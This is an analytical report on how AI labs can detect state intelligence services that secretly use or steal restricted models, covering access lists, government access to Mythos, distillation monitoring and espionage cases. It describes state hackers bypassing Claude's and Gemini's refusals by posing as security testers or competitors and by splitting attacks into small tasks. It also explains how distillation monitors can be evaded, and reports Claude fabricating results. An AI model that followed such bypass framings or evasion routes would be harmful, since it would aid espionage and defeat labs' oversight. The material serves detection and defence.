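1. **List everyone with access.** The list should name people as well as organisations, and include vendors, cloud providers' engineers and anyone who can copy the weights. It has failed if an investigation turns up a user, or a whole company, that isn't on it. A list that only ever grows is a warning sign, because people change jobs.

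2. **Give each partner separate credentials.** If every vendor uses the same login, the lab can see that a vendor leaked but not which one. Ideally each person has a login that works only from approved machines. Failure looks like one account that is active in two cities at once, or a vendor that can open models it was never hired to test.

3. **Log use per person, and read the logs.** An investigator should be able to tell who sent a particular request. Storing the records isn't enough. Anthropic's first search for Claude's break-ins covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, so the company later scanned 481 million. A search for hacking requests alone would also have missed the Discord group. The lab should ask whether this person, at this hour, had a reason to use the model at all.

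4. **Limit bulk transfer.** Weights are large, which helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second could carry that in a little over two hours, but a cap of 10 megabits per second stretches it to nine days, during which someone may notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind. The check has failed if a large transfer has no owner, or if staff routinely switch off the cap to get their work done. It would not have stopped Ding, because 2,000 pages of text make a small file.

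5. **Audit vendors.** The lab should test a vendor's environment itself, including whether it is connected to the internet, and ask who works there and what the vendor has lost in earlier breaches. Companies that supply ordinary office software need checking too. Failure looks like learning about a vendor's weakness from a journalist, as Anthropic apparently did in April.

6. **Plan for revocation.** The lab should be able to cut off one person, one partner or one vendor within hours, and should rehearse it. After Cathedral's test, Anthropic disabled the affected software until its suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. The plan has failed if the lab can stop a single user only by switching off the model for everyone. Nothing on this list can revoke stolen weights. For those, the plan has to say who will work out what is missing and whom the lab must tell.

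A lab that passes all six has shown that an ordinary insider or careless vendor would probably leave a trace. An empty log there is therefore better evidence that nobody took the model than it would be at a lab that does not pass. It is still not proof, because a top-tier intelligence service might be able to alter the logs.

### Screening staff by nationality

Some security officials would go further and keep citizens of hostile states away from the most sensitive work. China, for example, legally obliges its citizens to cooperate with its intelligence services, and many of those working abroad have parents or siblings whom the Chinese police could threaten. These pressures apply even to an employee who is entirely loyal to the lab.

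A ban on Chinese employees would be very damaging. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 researchers who had taken their first degree in China made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those who had taken it in the United States. If one in a thousand Chinese employees were working for a state, a ban would exclude 999 innocent people for each agent. Some of those excluded would take what they know to Chinese labs, which the ban is partly meant to prevent.

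Unfair treatment of staff is also a security problem, because employees who think their employer sees them as suspects are unlikely to report an odd message from a recruiter. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of espionage and research-security prosecutions, in 2022 after critics accused it of treating scientists of Chinese descent as suspects. According to The Wire China, the defence at Ding's trial argued that he was being persecuted for planning a start-up while still employed, a common habit in Silicon Valley. The jury rejected that account of the theft.

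Nationality is also a poor guide to who will betray an employer. A nationality check would have cleared Peter Williams, an Australian who sold Trenchant's hacking tools to a Russian broker, and William Bell, an American who gave radar secrets to Polish intelligence.

Screening by role is therefore better than a general ban. The lab should repeatedly run the same checks on everyone who can copy weights or change the logs, whatever their nationality, covering debts, outside jobs and foreign government funding. Ding was running a company in China while Google employed him, and questions about outside work would have forced him to disclose it or lie. The lab can reasonably consider foreign family ties when deciding how much support and supervision to give someone in these few jobs.

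Some foreign employees' work may need a deemed-export licence, so a lab needs to ask about citizenship for the jobs the rule covers. The rule doesn't justify keeping a Chinese engineer out of work that needs no licence.

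## Checking access by home and allied governments

The intelligence services of home and allied governments usually get a restricted model through another government agency, a contractor, a testing institute or an unpublished arrangement with the lab. The lab then usually knows that the government has its model, but it may not know which agency is using it or for what. These services rarely need to use a false name or bribe an engineer, though the FBI did use a cover name to buy from the spyware company NSO.

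### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA began using Mythos Preview while its parent department was trying to drive Anthropic out of government work. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the models without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these events among the undisputed facts.

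The California court suspended these measures on 26 March. But the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic under another statute, and on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The label was still in force later that month, when Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview.

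Only one of Axios' two unnamed sources said the NSA was among the organisations Anthropic had approved but not named, and one said other parts of the Pentagon were using the model too. Neither explained what the NSA did with it. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment.

Anthropic has since told the California court that it gave "government partners" access to Mythos, without naming them in the passage the judge cited. The judge mentioned the NSA but relied on news reports, so the order doesn't independently confirm that the agency used the model. Anthropic also said its work to secure critical software came "at no cost to national security customers". If the NSA's access was free, procurement records may not show a purchase.

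The White House soon acted as though the government depended on the model. In late April it opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies. One reason was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which also relied on an anonymous official.

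In early June the Financial Times reported that the Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA were helping it use Mythos for offensive operations. According to Paganini, two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set the model up. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the operations are directed against China and Iran, but the article's text says only that Mythos could be used there. Paganini's and The Decoder's articles both rely on the Financial Times, so they count as one source.

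Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave the closest thing to an on-the-record confirmation at a hearing on 11 June. He said that Mythos had needed only hours to break into nearly all of the government's classified systems, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. According to DiMolfetta, an unnamed US official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised test of the government's own networks. AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that a second unnamed official confirmed that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified systems. The NSA declined to comment.

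The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June then led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for everyone. One person told DiMolfetta that some NSA analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose it. Another person thought the agency might still use earlier versions "under prior arrangements", which is plausible because other early users kept Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco kept it, though the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

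However, a US official reportedly said that the NSA's red teams, which test the government's defences by attacking them, had lost Mythos altogether because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for early users. Glasswing's other members included the companies that kept access. The accounts may describe different teams or different versions of the model. The claim that "the NSA has Mythos" is too vague to check unless it specifies which part of the agency had which version on which date.

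The NSA has very likely used Mythos. Several news organisations reported this from their own sources, a senator with access to intelligence briefings spoke publicly about the tests, and nobody involved has denied it. The evidence for testing government networks is stronger than the evidence for attacking foreign ones, which comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources. No public evidence shows that the NSA has used the model in a live attack.

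The NSA's current position is less clear. In August the California court ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November. The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its systems, although the White House has authorised one of the Pentagon's agencies to use an Anthropic model. There appears to be no public report on whether the analysts got Mythos 5 back after the export restriction ended, or whether the government signed the contract it was finalising with Anthropic in May.

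### Testing institutes

Governments have set up institutes to test the most capable models, often before release. An institute may therefore have a model that its country's intelligence services can't yet buy.

Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos through Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the science ministry. The most obvious counterpart is GCHQ, which intercepts communications for Britain, though Axios did not name it. Axios also did not explain how this access works. GCHQ officers might send their own requests to the model, ask the institute's staff to run particular tests, or only read the results. GCHQ could use the model as it liked only in the first case.

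The AI Security Institute's published account of testing Mythos Preview doesn't settle this. It refers to "our colleagues at the National Cyber Security Centre", the part of GCHQ that advises on defence against hackers. That wording could be ordinary politeness between government bodies, though GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the institute's predecessor when Britain created it in 2023.

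An investigator with access to the institute's records should ask who holds the accounts, including staff on loan from other agencies, and whether the agreement with the lab lets the institute share access or only findings. The requests sent to the model may also help distinguish testing from an intelligence operation. A tester gives many models the same tasks, usually with known answers and on practice networks. A request that names a real ministry's mail server, and that nobody repeats with another model, looks more like an operation.

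A lab can close this channel by withholding a model from the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic did not give the institute the model before its launch on 1 September 2026, although it gave it to similar American bodies. British officials reportedly saw this as part of a protectionist shift among American companies. Unless GCHQ had another arrangement, it would also have missed that version. The exclusion was temporary, since the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

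In the United States, the main testing body has been the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements don't show that an intelligence service has the models. The NSA seems to have obtained Mythos separately, and in April the cybersecurity agency CISA did not have it, according to Axios.

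President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the NSA a formal part in the process. It orders a classified method of measuring models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Labs can voluntarily give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government.

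The order requires "appropriate" conditions on confidentiality, security, use and nondisclosure, but doesn't specify those conditions or which agencies may handle a model during the 30 days. The NSA is an obvious candidate, because its director can hardly judge a model's hacking abilities without test results.

Officials then wrote a more detailed framework, which might answer these questions, but decided not to publish it. The Next Web reported that the tests and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. Sources described by Axios as briefed on White House meetings said the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It is also unclear whether an allied government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). British officials didn't answer Axios' questions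 about it.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued four agencies for the framework, the names of participants and the rules on access, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. The group asked for the unclassified records by 30 September. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Less is also published about the tests than before, because officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo.

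Secrecy about the conditions on use matters because testing a model's hacking ability can reveal software flaws that an intelligence service wants. If Mythos finds an unknown flaw in a common operating system during a test, a service could exploit that flaw later without ever using the model in an operation. The executive order sets up a clearinghouse, which the NSA helps to run, to find such flaws and get them fixed. But the US government also has a long-standing process for deciding whether to report a flaw to the manufacturer or keep it for spying. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell whether the clearinghouse or this process handles flaws found in the 30 days of early access.

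### Contractors and clouds

The January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shows that a lab may learn little about how the military uses its model when a contractor supplies it.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the US military had used Claude in the raid that captured Maduro, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* notes that the Journal's sources were anonymous and that Anthropic declined to say whether the report was true. An unnamed official then complained that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical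 matters".

In March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, repeated the complaint under his own name. He said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid, according to Fortune (2026). He was vaguer in a court declaration, where he referred to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor about an operation.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's records to show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or just Claude's ability to do the task. Both sides agreed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use in question. The court's account of the incident doesn't mention Palantir or Venezuela. That account and Michael's podcast interview together make the Journal's report credible, but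 the public still doesn't know what Claude did in the raid. None of these statements identifies an intelligence service as the user.

The same order explains why Anthropic might have had to ask. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions made for national security customers. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The court called these limits "purely contractual". Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's requests, and it can't change the model or shut it down once someone else has installed it.

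This is unusually good evidence because the Pentagon had a strong reason to argue the opposite. It had justified the supply chain label partly by warning that Anthropic might have a back door into the model, but it backed away from that claim in court. The terms for Mythos are not public, but if they are similar, any use of it by the NSA for offensive hacking would not have broken Anthropic's rules.

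An investigator should therefore establish which version an agency used. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic found out and worked with its partners to fix the problem. The commercial version also has safeguards that can spot harmful activity as it happens. Claude Gov gives requests a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. An official auditor could ask the agency or its contractor for them.

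Microsoft had a similar problem with an allied service. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Israel's defence ministry was openly a Microsoft customer and didn't need a front company, but Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

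In May 2025, after a first investigation, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds run with other providers.

The Guardian's report led Microsoft to review the matter again. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, published on 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions belonging to "a unit" of the ministry. Smith did not name Unit 8200, so that identification comes from the journalists.

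Microsoft reviewed its own business records and did not read the customer's files. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get because of its promises about customer privacy. A cloud company can see how much storage a customer rents, where it is and which AI services run beside it, without knowing whether the files contain intercepted calls. Microsoft's billing records were enough to support a detailed allegation from outsiders, but Microsoft hadn't discovered the problem from them. The case involved ordinary cloud products, not a restricted model. A lab whose model runs inside another company's cloud could easily have less information than Microsoft did.

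### The dispute over unpublished access

Intelligence agencies have always bought tools quietly, because a target who knows about a tool can prepare for it. Defenders of the NSA's arrangement can also argue that Anthropic wasn't deceived. The company has supplied intelligence agencies since 2024, wrote more permissive terms for them, and reportedly sent its own engineers to help. Amodei has said publicly that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not to private companies. According to The Next Web, a White House official defended withholding the testing framework by telling reporters that the government would not "broadcast" something to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

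Some oversight also happens out of public view. US law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, and Warner's remark suggests that the NSA's director had briefed him about Mythos. However, it isn't obvious that an agency's choice of AI model counts as a reportable intelligence activity. If Warner did misunderstand the briefing, as the unnamed official claimed, then one of the few legislators in a position to know gave the public a badly wrong account.

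Critics think unpublished access lets an agency escape the lab's limits and oversight by Congress and the courts. Much of their published criticism is about the testing framework, not the NSA's use of Mythos. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that an unpublished testing regime violates the rule of law and could become as prescriptive as a licensing system. The AI Now Institute, which usually wants more regulation of AI, raised the possibility that governments could use harmful capabilities that companies are still building or testing. A summary in Small Wars Journal called the NSA's arrangement "legally murky" because the agency was hosting engineers from a company the Pentagon had blacklisted.

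Critics are right that Anthropic can't reliably detect misuse by a government customer. Anthropic consented to the NSA's access, so the agency didn't steal the model, but it could still be breaking the terms. Based on the evidence in the California case, Anthropic would have no technical way of finding out if a customer used an installed copy of Claude Gov to spy on Americans. Engineers working inside an agency might notice, but they might see only the projects they were hired to help with, and secrecy rules could stop them from telling their employer.

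The courts are a weaker check than the California case may suggest. That case produced the best public description of how the Pentagon uses Claude, but only because the Pentagon acted against its supplier and the supplier sued. People under surveillance usually don't know it, so they can't sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and others who brought it couldn't show that the agency would intercept their communications.

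A government agency can disclose an agreement with an AI company without revealing its operations. The Pentagon did so in July 2025, when it announced an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. An intelligence agency could publish the supplier's name, the date and the forbidden uses, and keep everything else classified. The best argument for secrecy is that targets would learn too much, but that is a reason to hide operations, not the existence of an agreement. Some tools are exceptions because they are so specialised that their names reveal the target, but this doesn't apply to a general-purpose model like Claude.

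### What would settle a particular case

An investigator should look for three things: a contract, a stated use and a means of audit.

The contract shows whether the lab knowingly served the agency. It has to cover the right agency, model version and dates, because a contract signed in June doesn't authorise use in April, and permission for Mythos Preview may not extend to Mythos 5. If access was free, the equivalent may be an email or an entry on a list of approved users. If the lab has no record of the agency, the investigator should treat it as a concealed user, even though its government is friendly.

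The stated use has to be narrow enough to compare with what the agency did. For example, "cybersecurity" could cover both fixing the NSA's own network and breaking into Iran's, while "finding flaws in systems the agency operates" would cover only the first.

An audit shows whether the agency kept to that use. Someone outside the team using the model has to be able to read the team's requests, or at least their risk scores. For a classified system, the auditor would probably be an inspector general or cleared staff of a congressional committee.

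| Case | Contract | Stated use | Means of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and Mythos | Under negotiation in May 2026; no public record of signature | Not public; unnamed sources describe both defensive tests and offensive work | None public |
| British services and Mythos | None public; access reportedly through the AI Security Institute | The institute's purpose is testing; the services' own use is not public | None public |
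| Pentagon and Claude through contractors | Yes, between Anthropic and the contractor | Broad, with two prohibited uses | Risk scores exist, but Anthropic can't see them |
| Unit 8200 and Azure | Yes, between Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry | Mass surveillance of civilians prohibited | Microsoft checked its business records, not the content |

The Azure case is the only publicly known case of a supplier cutting off a government user for breaking its terms, and Microsoft acted only after journalists had reported the use. Without an audit, a contract can show that the agency's access was authorised, but not that the agency stayed within the lab's limits. An investigator would need the agency's own records or a source inside it to establish that.

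## Finding a concealed state user and identifying the state

A consultant in Bamako used one Claude subscription to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic described the case in September 2026 and said the system covered roughly 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The company banned the account, but the system ran on local machines with other AI models, so the ban only stopped further development.

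A lab can detect a distiller with thousands of accounts through the links between them. The consultant apparently had one account, so the main clue was the work done on it. A lab therefore needs different methods to find the two kinds of user, and further evidence to show that a state is behind either.

### Links between accounts

A single account's daily use often looks ordinary, but the rate varies between campaigns. In the first count of the Alibaba campaign, each account made about 26 exchanges a day, but on the campaign's busiest day the average was around 850. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, or about six a day each. Zhipu, another Chinese company, put about 280 exchanges a day through each of 273 accounts. A daily cap might have caught Zhipu, but one low enough to catch Moonshot would block most working programmers.

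Labs therefore look for links between accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported finding shared payment methods and repetitive prompts. It also reported that DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times, which suggested that someone was dividing one job among them. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms.

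Anthropic has not explained how its detectors work, so independent research is a better guide to what they could achieve. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how well a lab could detect distillation from the text of requests alone. Khilar added 50 accounts to a public log of real chatbot conversations. These accounts shared a distillation job, and each sent about as much as a typical user. Monitors that checked accounts one at a time caught almost nothing. Those that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar requests caught the simplest campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. When the distillers padded their requests with ordinary questions, the best monitor still caught them in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks.

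These results overstate how well the method works, because the 50 accounts made up at least 14 per cent of the users in each test. When the share was 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no monitor that caught campaigns with an acceptable rate of false alarms. At a lab with a million accounts, 50 would be 0.005 per cent. The monitor also detects coordination of any kind. When a few accounts ran a standard maths test on the model, as an honest customer comparing products might, it raised an alarm in about 80 per cent of weeks.

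Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, ignored the text and used only the times when each request arrived and its answer finished. For example, eight copies of a program might share a list of 40 accounts, with each copy waiting for an answer before sending its next request through the next account on the list. No more than eight accounts would ever be busy at once, and the busy ones would tend to be neighbours on the list, whereas 40 unrelated people would use their accounts independently of one another.

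Khilar tested whether the method could find the rest of a campaign's accounts when given a fifth of them. Using 20 minutes of traffic, it ranked a campaign account above an unrelated one 92 to 100 per cent of the time for several common ways of dividing the work among accounts. It also found two real relays, of 46 and 56 accounts, in the traffic of a commercial AI service. A distiller can evade detection by giving each copy of the program its own account, although this slows the work when the lab sets tight limits on each account. The method also cannot distinguish a distiller from a company that spreads an honest job over several of its own accounts. Timing can therefore show that one program is using a set of accounts, but not who runs it or why.

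A lab can combine the two methods, using suspicious text to find the first few accounts and timing to find the others. But if an intelligence officer types requests into a single account, neither method has anything to compare.

### Requests typical of intelligence work

Most of the state-linked users in Anthropic's September report revealed themselves through the work they asked for. A local Chinese state security bureau, part of the system under the Ministry of State Security, used Claude to write daily briefings on overseas dissidents in a government format. The bureau also wrote a manual telling colleagues how to make Claude play an intelligence analyst. Another user, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, had Claude draft messages in Syrian Arabic to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters. Claude is barred in China, so if Anthropic is right about the bureau, a Chinese intelligence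 service has used a restricted model. These users had Anthropic's ordinary commercial models, not Mythos.

Some users said who they were. The people running three Iranian propaganda operations hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. One user in China mentioned being an information security officer for the state. More careful users would leave out such details, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless ones.

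Many espionage tasks also have innocent versions. Security companies scan networks for weaknesses, and journalists compile files on officials. A Russian buyer who used Claude to get European goods through third countries sent price enquiries and tender documents that each looked mundane on their own. Working for a hostile state doesn't prove espionage either. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

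A lab may need an outside tip to find a suspicious account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* attributes the company's leads to its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. OpenAI, for instance, warned Anthropic about a user who had returned after a ban, and the warning led Anthropic to a network of fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

Labs need to agree on what they are looking for before they can share leads. *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes distillation that a model's developer has authorised from adversarial distillation. Shared addresses and card details probably go out of date quickly because proxies replace their accounts, but a description of how a group works should stay useful for longer.

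### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a lab has a million accounts, 50 of which belong to concealed state users. The lab's first test catches 90 per cent of the state accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 45 state accounts and about 1,000 others, so only about 4 per cent of the flagged accounts belong to a state.

The lab then runs a second test on the flagged accounts, which catches 80 per cent of the state users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. This leaves 36 state users and about 10 innocent people, few enough for investigators to check by hand.

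If the intelligence service uses the model sparingly, the first test might catch only 10 per cent of its accounts, or five. The second test would keep four of those, along with the same 10 innocent users. The other 46 state accounts would go undetected.

| | State users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 45 | About 1,000 | 4% |
| Both tests | 36 | About 10 | 78% |
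| Both tests, sparing use | 4 | About 10 | 29% |

The same result follows from the odds. Before any test, the odds that an account belongs to a concealed state user are about 1 to 20,000. Each test multiplies the odds by its hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate:

1/20,000 × (0.90 / 0.001) × (0.80 / 0.01) = 3.6

That is 36 state users for every 10 innocent ones. If the first test's hit rate falls to 10 per cent, its factor drops from 900 to 100 and the final odds drop to 0.4.

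The multiplication is valid only if the two tests' errors are independent. If one test looks for VPNs and the other for a mismatch between a customer's card and network address, an Iranian exile with an innocent reason to use a VPN could fail both. A test of payment records and a test of what the user asks are more likely to be independent.

These numbers are invented, and the published error rates don't replace them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news summary of that post, reports that the classifier involved raises false alarms less than 0.1 per cent of the time and that Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of their first attack. But the classifier looks for attempts to extract Claude's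 written reasoning, which distillers want for training but a spy who wants a document translated doesn't need.

Labs may not know their own error rates either, because they rarely learn the truth about an account. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) simulated a lab's users so that the truth about each one was known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a detector scored 0.993 against the truth but only 0.313 against the labels a real safety team would have had, because those labels were so often wrong or missing. A lab that tests its detector against past bans could misjudge it in the same way, because it would count an undiscovered spy as an innocent customer.

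### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case of a state-linked group using a restricted model is one that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and published that November. A group that Anthropic described as Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

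The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. At its peak the group sent several requests a second, faster than anyone could type.

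Anthropic wrote that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It spent the next ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. But it gave no start date, so outsiders can't tell whether the group had used Claude for days or months before being detected.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could look for. The report also gave no reasons for attributing the campaign to China. Anthropic had a commercial interest, since it used the case to recommend AI for cyber defence.

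The critics were right that nobody outside Anthropic could check the attribution. The hacking itself is easier to believe, because Anthropic admitted that its product had broken into real organisations and that its safeguards had failed at first. It also made Claude look less impressive by disclosing that Claude sometimes invented results or claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and that the group relied mostly on existing open-source tools.

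The September 2026 report is better in this respect because it lists domains, addresses or other traces for many cases and explains how Anthropic identified the user in several. Its most important hacking case involves a Russian-speaking group that spied on Ukrainian and European governments and stole plans from drone makers. Anthropic considered its findings consistent with public reporting that the group is Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments have tied to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

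### Other companies' reports, and who noticed first

Microsoft had published an analysis of part of the same Russian operation in July 2026, describing how the hackers took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices. Anthropic saw the hackers' requests to Claude, while Microsoft studied how they stole data and delivered the malware. Because the two companies observed different parts of the operation, their accounts are better evidence than two articles based on one anonymous source. However, the dates of the accounts don't show which company found the group first.

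Microsoft and OpenAI had made a more specific accusation in February 2024, when OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups. One was Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft linked to the GRU's Unit 26165. The group had used OpenAI's models to research satellite communications and radar and to get help with scripts. An engineering student might have made the same requests, but Microsoft had followed the group's hacking for years, so it had evidence from outside the chatbot.

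Google reported in November 2025 that a hacker it linked to China had got around the Gemini model's refusals by claiming to be in a hacking competition. The trick resembles the one used on Claude. In 2026, according to Khilar, Google also reported a distillation campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, but such a campaign is not evidence that an intelligence service was involved.

The table includes some non-state cases because they show how long a concealed user can last.

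| Case | Who noticed first | What is public about the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Anthropic | No start date; ten days to map the campaign |
| MiniMax's distillation campaign | Anthropic | No start date; found before MiniMax released the model it was training |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | All Eyes on Wagner, a research project | Not public |
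| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | OpenAI | Not public |
| Russian freelancers building an armed drone swarm | Anthropic | At most three and a half months |
| Criminals using a victim's Claude key | Not public | Used for about three weeks |
| Political hacker using stolen keys | Not public | Used for about a month |
| Outsiders using Mythos Preview | Apparently Bloomberg | About two weeks |

Anthropic itself found most of the cases in its September report, which is a better record than sellers of machine tools and electronics had before AI. But the comparison is biased in the labs' favour, because much of the table comes from their own reports and a user they missed wouldn't appear in it. The missing start dates are also a serious gap, since a lab that catches a state user after two days has lost much less than one that takes a year.

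### What the lab can't see

Some business customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the lab doesn't keep their requests and answers. One reseller used a service with such an agreement to hide the requests of dozens of life scientists, including virologists linked to military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not sell. Anthropic discovered the reseller's platform in May 2026 after its filter blocked a request about making a virus more dangerous. The platform's developers had also used Claude through accounts outside the zero-retention service, which gave Anthropic more to investigate. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners.

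A stolen API key hides a state user in a different way, because the requests appear in the lab's logs under a real customer with a good payment history. The political hacker in the table wrote software that rotated between stolen keys so that each owner's normal traffic would hide the extra requests. Intelligence services routinely steal passwords, so they could easily do the same. The key's owner may discover the theft before the lab does, by noticing unexpected charges on the bill.

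The chain can also be so long that the state user doesn't know which model is answering. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own Kimi model's. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek likewise forwarded data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry. Both users therefore appeared in Anthropic's logs, although apparently neither had tried to use Claude.

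When a cloud provider resells Anthropic's models, Anthropic may not know the customer's name, even though the provider does. On a classified network, Anthropic can't see the requests at all, as the California case showed.

The use of copied weights is the hardest for a lab to detect because the lab receives no requests. If someone sells or publishes a model, the lab can at least test whether that model resembles its own. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of how to prove distillation, detected every distilled model in a small trial with no false alarms. But the method assumes that the examiner has some of the suspect model's training data and knows how its developer trained it. An intelligence service that keeps a model on its own network will provide neither, and outsiders may never learn that the model exists. Network logs from the time of the theft, or a defector, would be more useful.

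### Monitoring and customers' privacy

Anthropic argues that it needs to keep some data to recognise dangerous users, and the virology case supports this. But a lab can't search for spies without looking at innocent people's conversations. The requests that Chinese labs forwarded to Claude contained names, email addresses and company secrets belonging to hundreds of people. Those people had not chosen to use Anthropic, but their data still ended up in an Anthropic investigation.

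The people most affected by closer monitoring may include those a hostile intelligence service targets. A Uyghur activist abroad may use a VPN, pay in an unusual way and ask about Chinese police units, all of which could look suspicious. If the lab keeps the activist's requests for years, someone could later steal them or obtain them through a court order. Lawyers and doctors have similar reasons to want a supplier that keeps no record of their requests.

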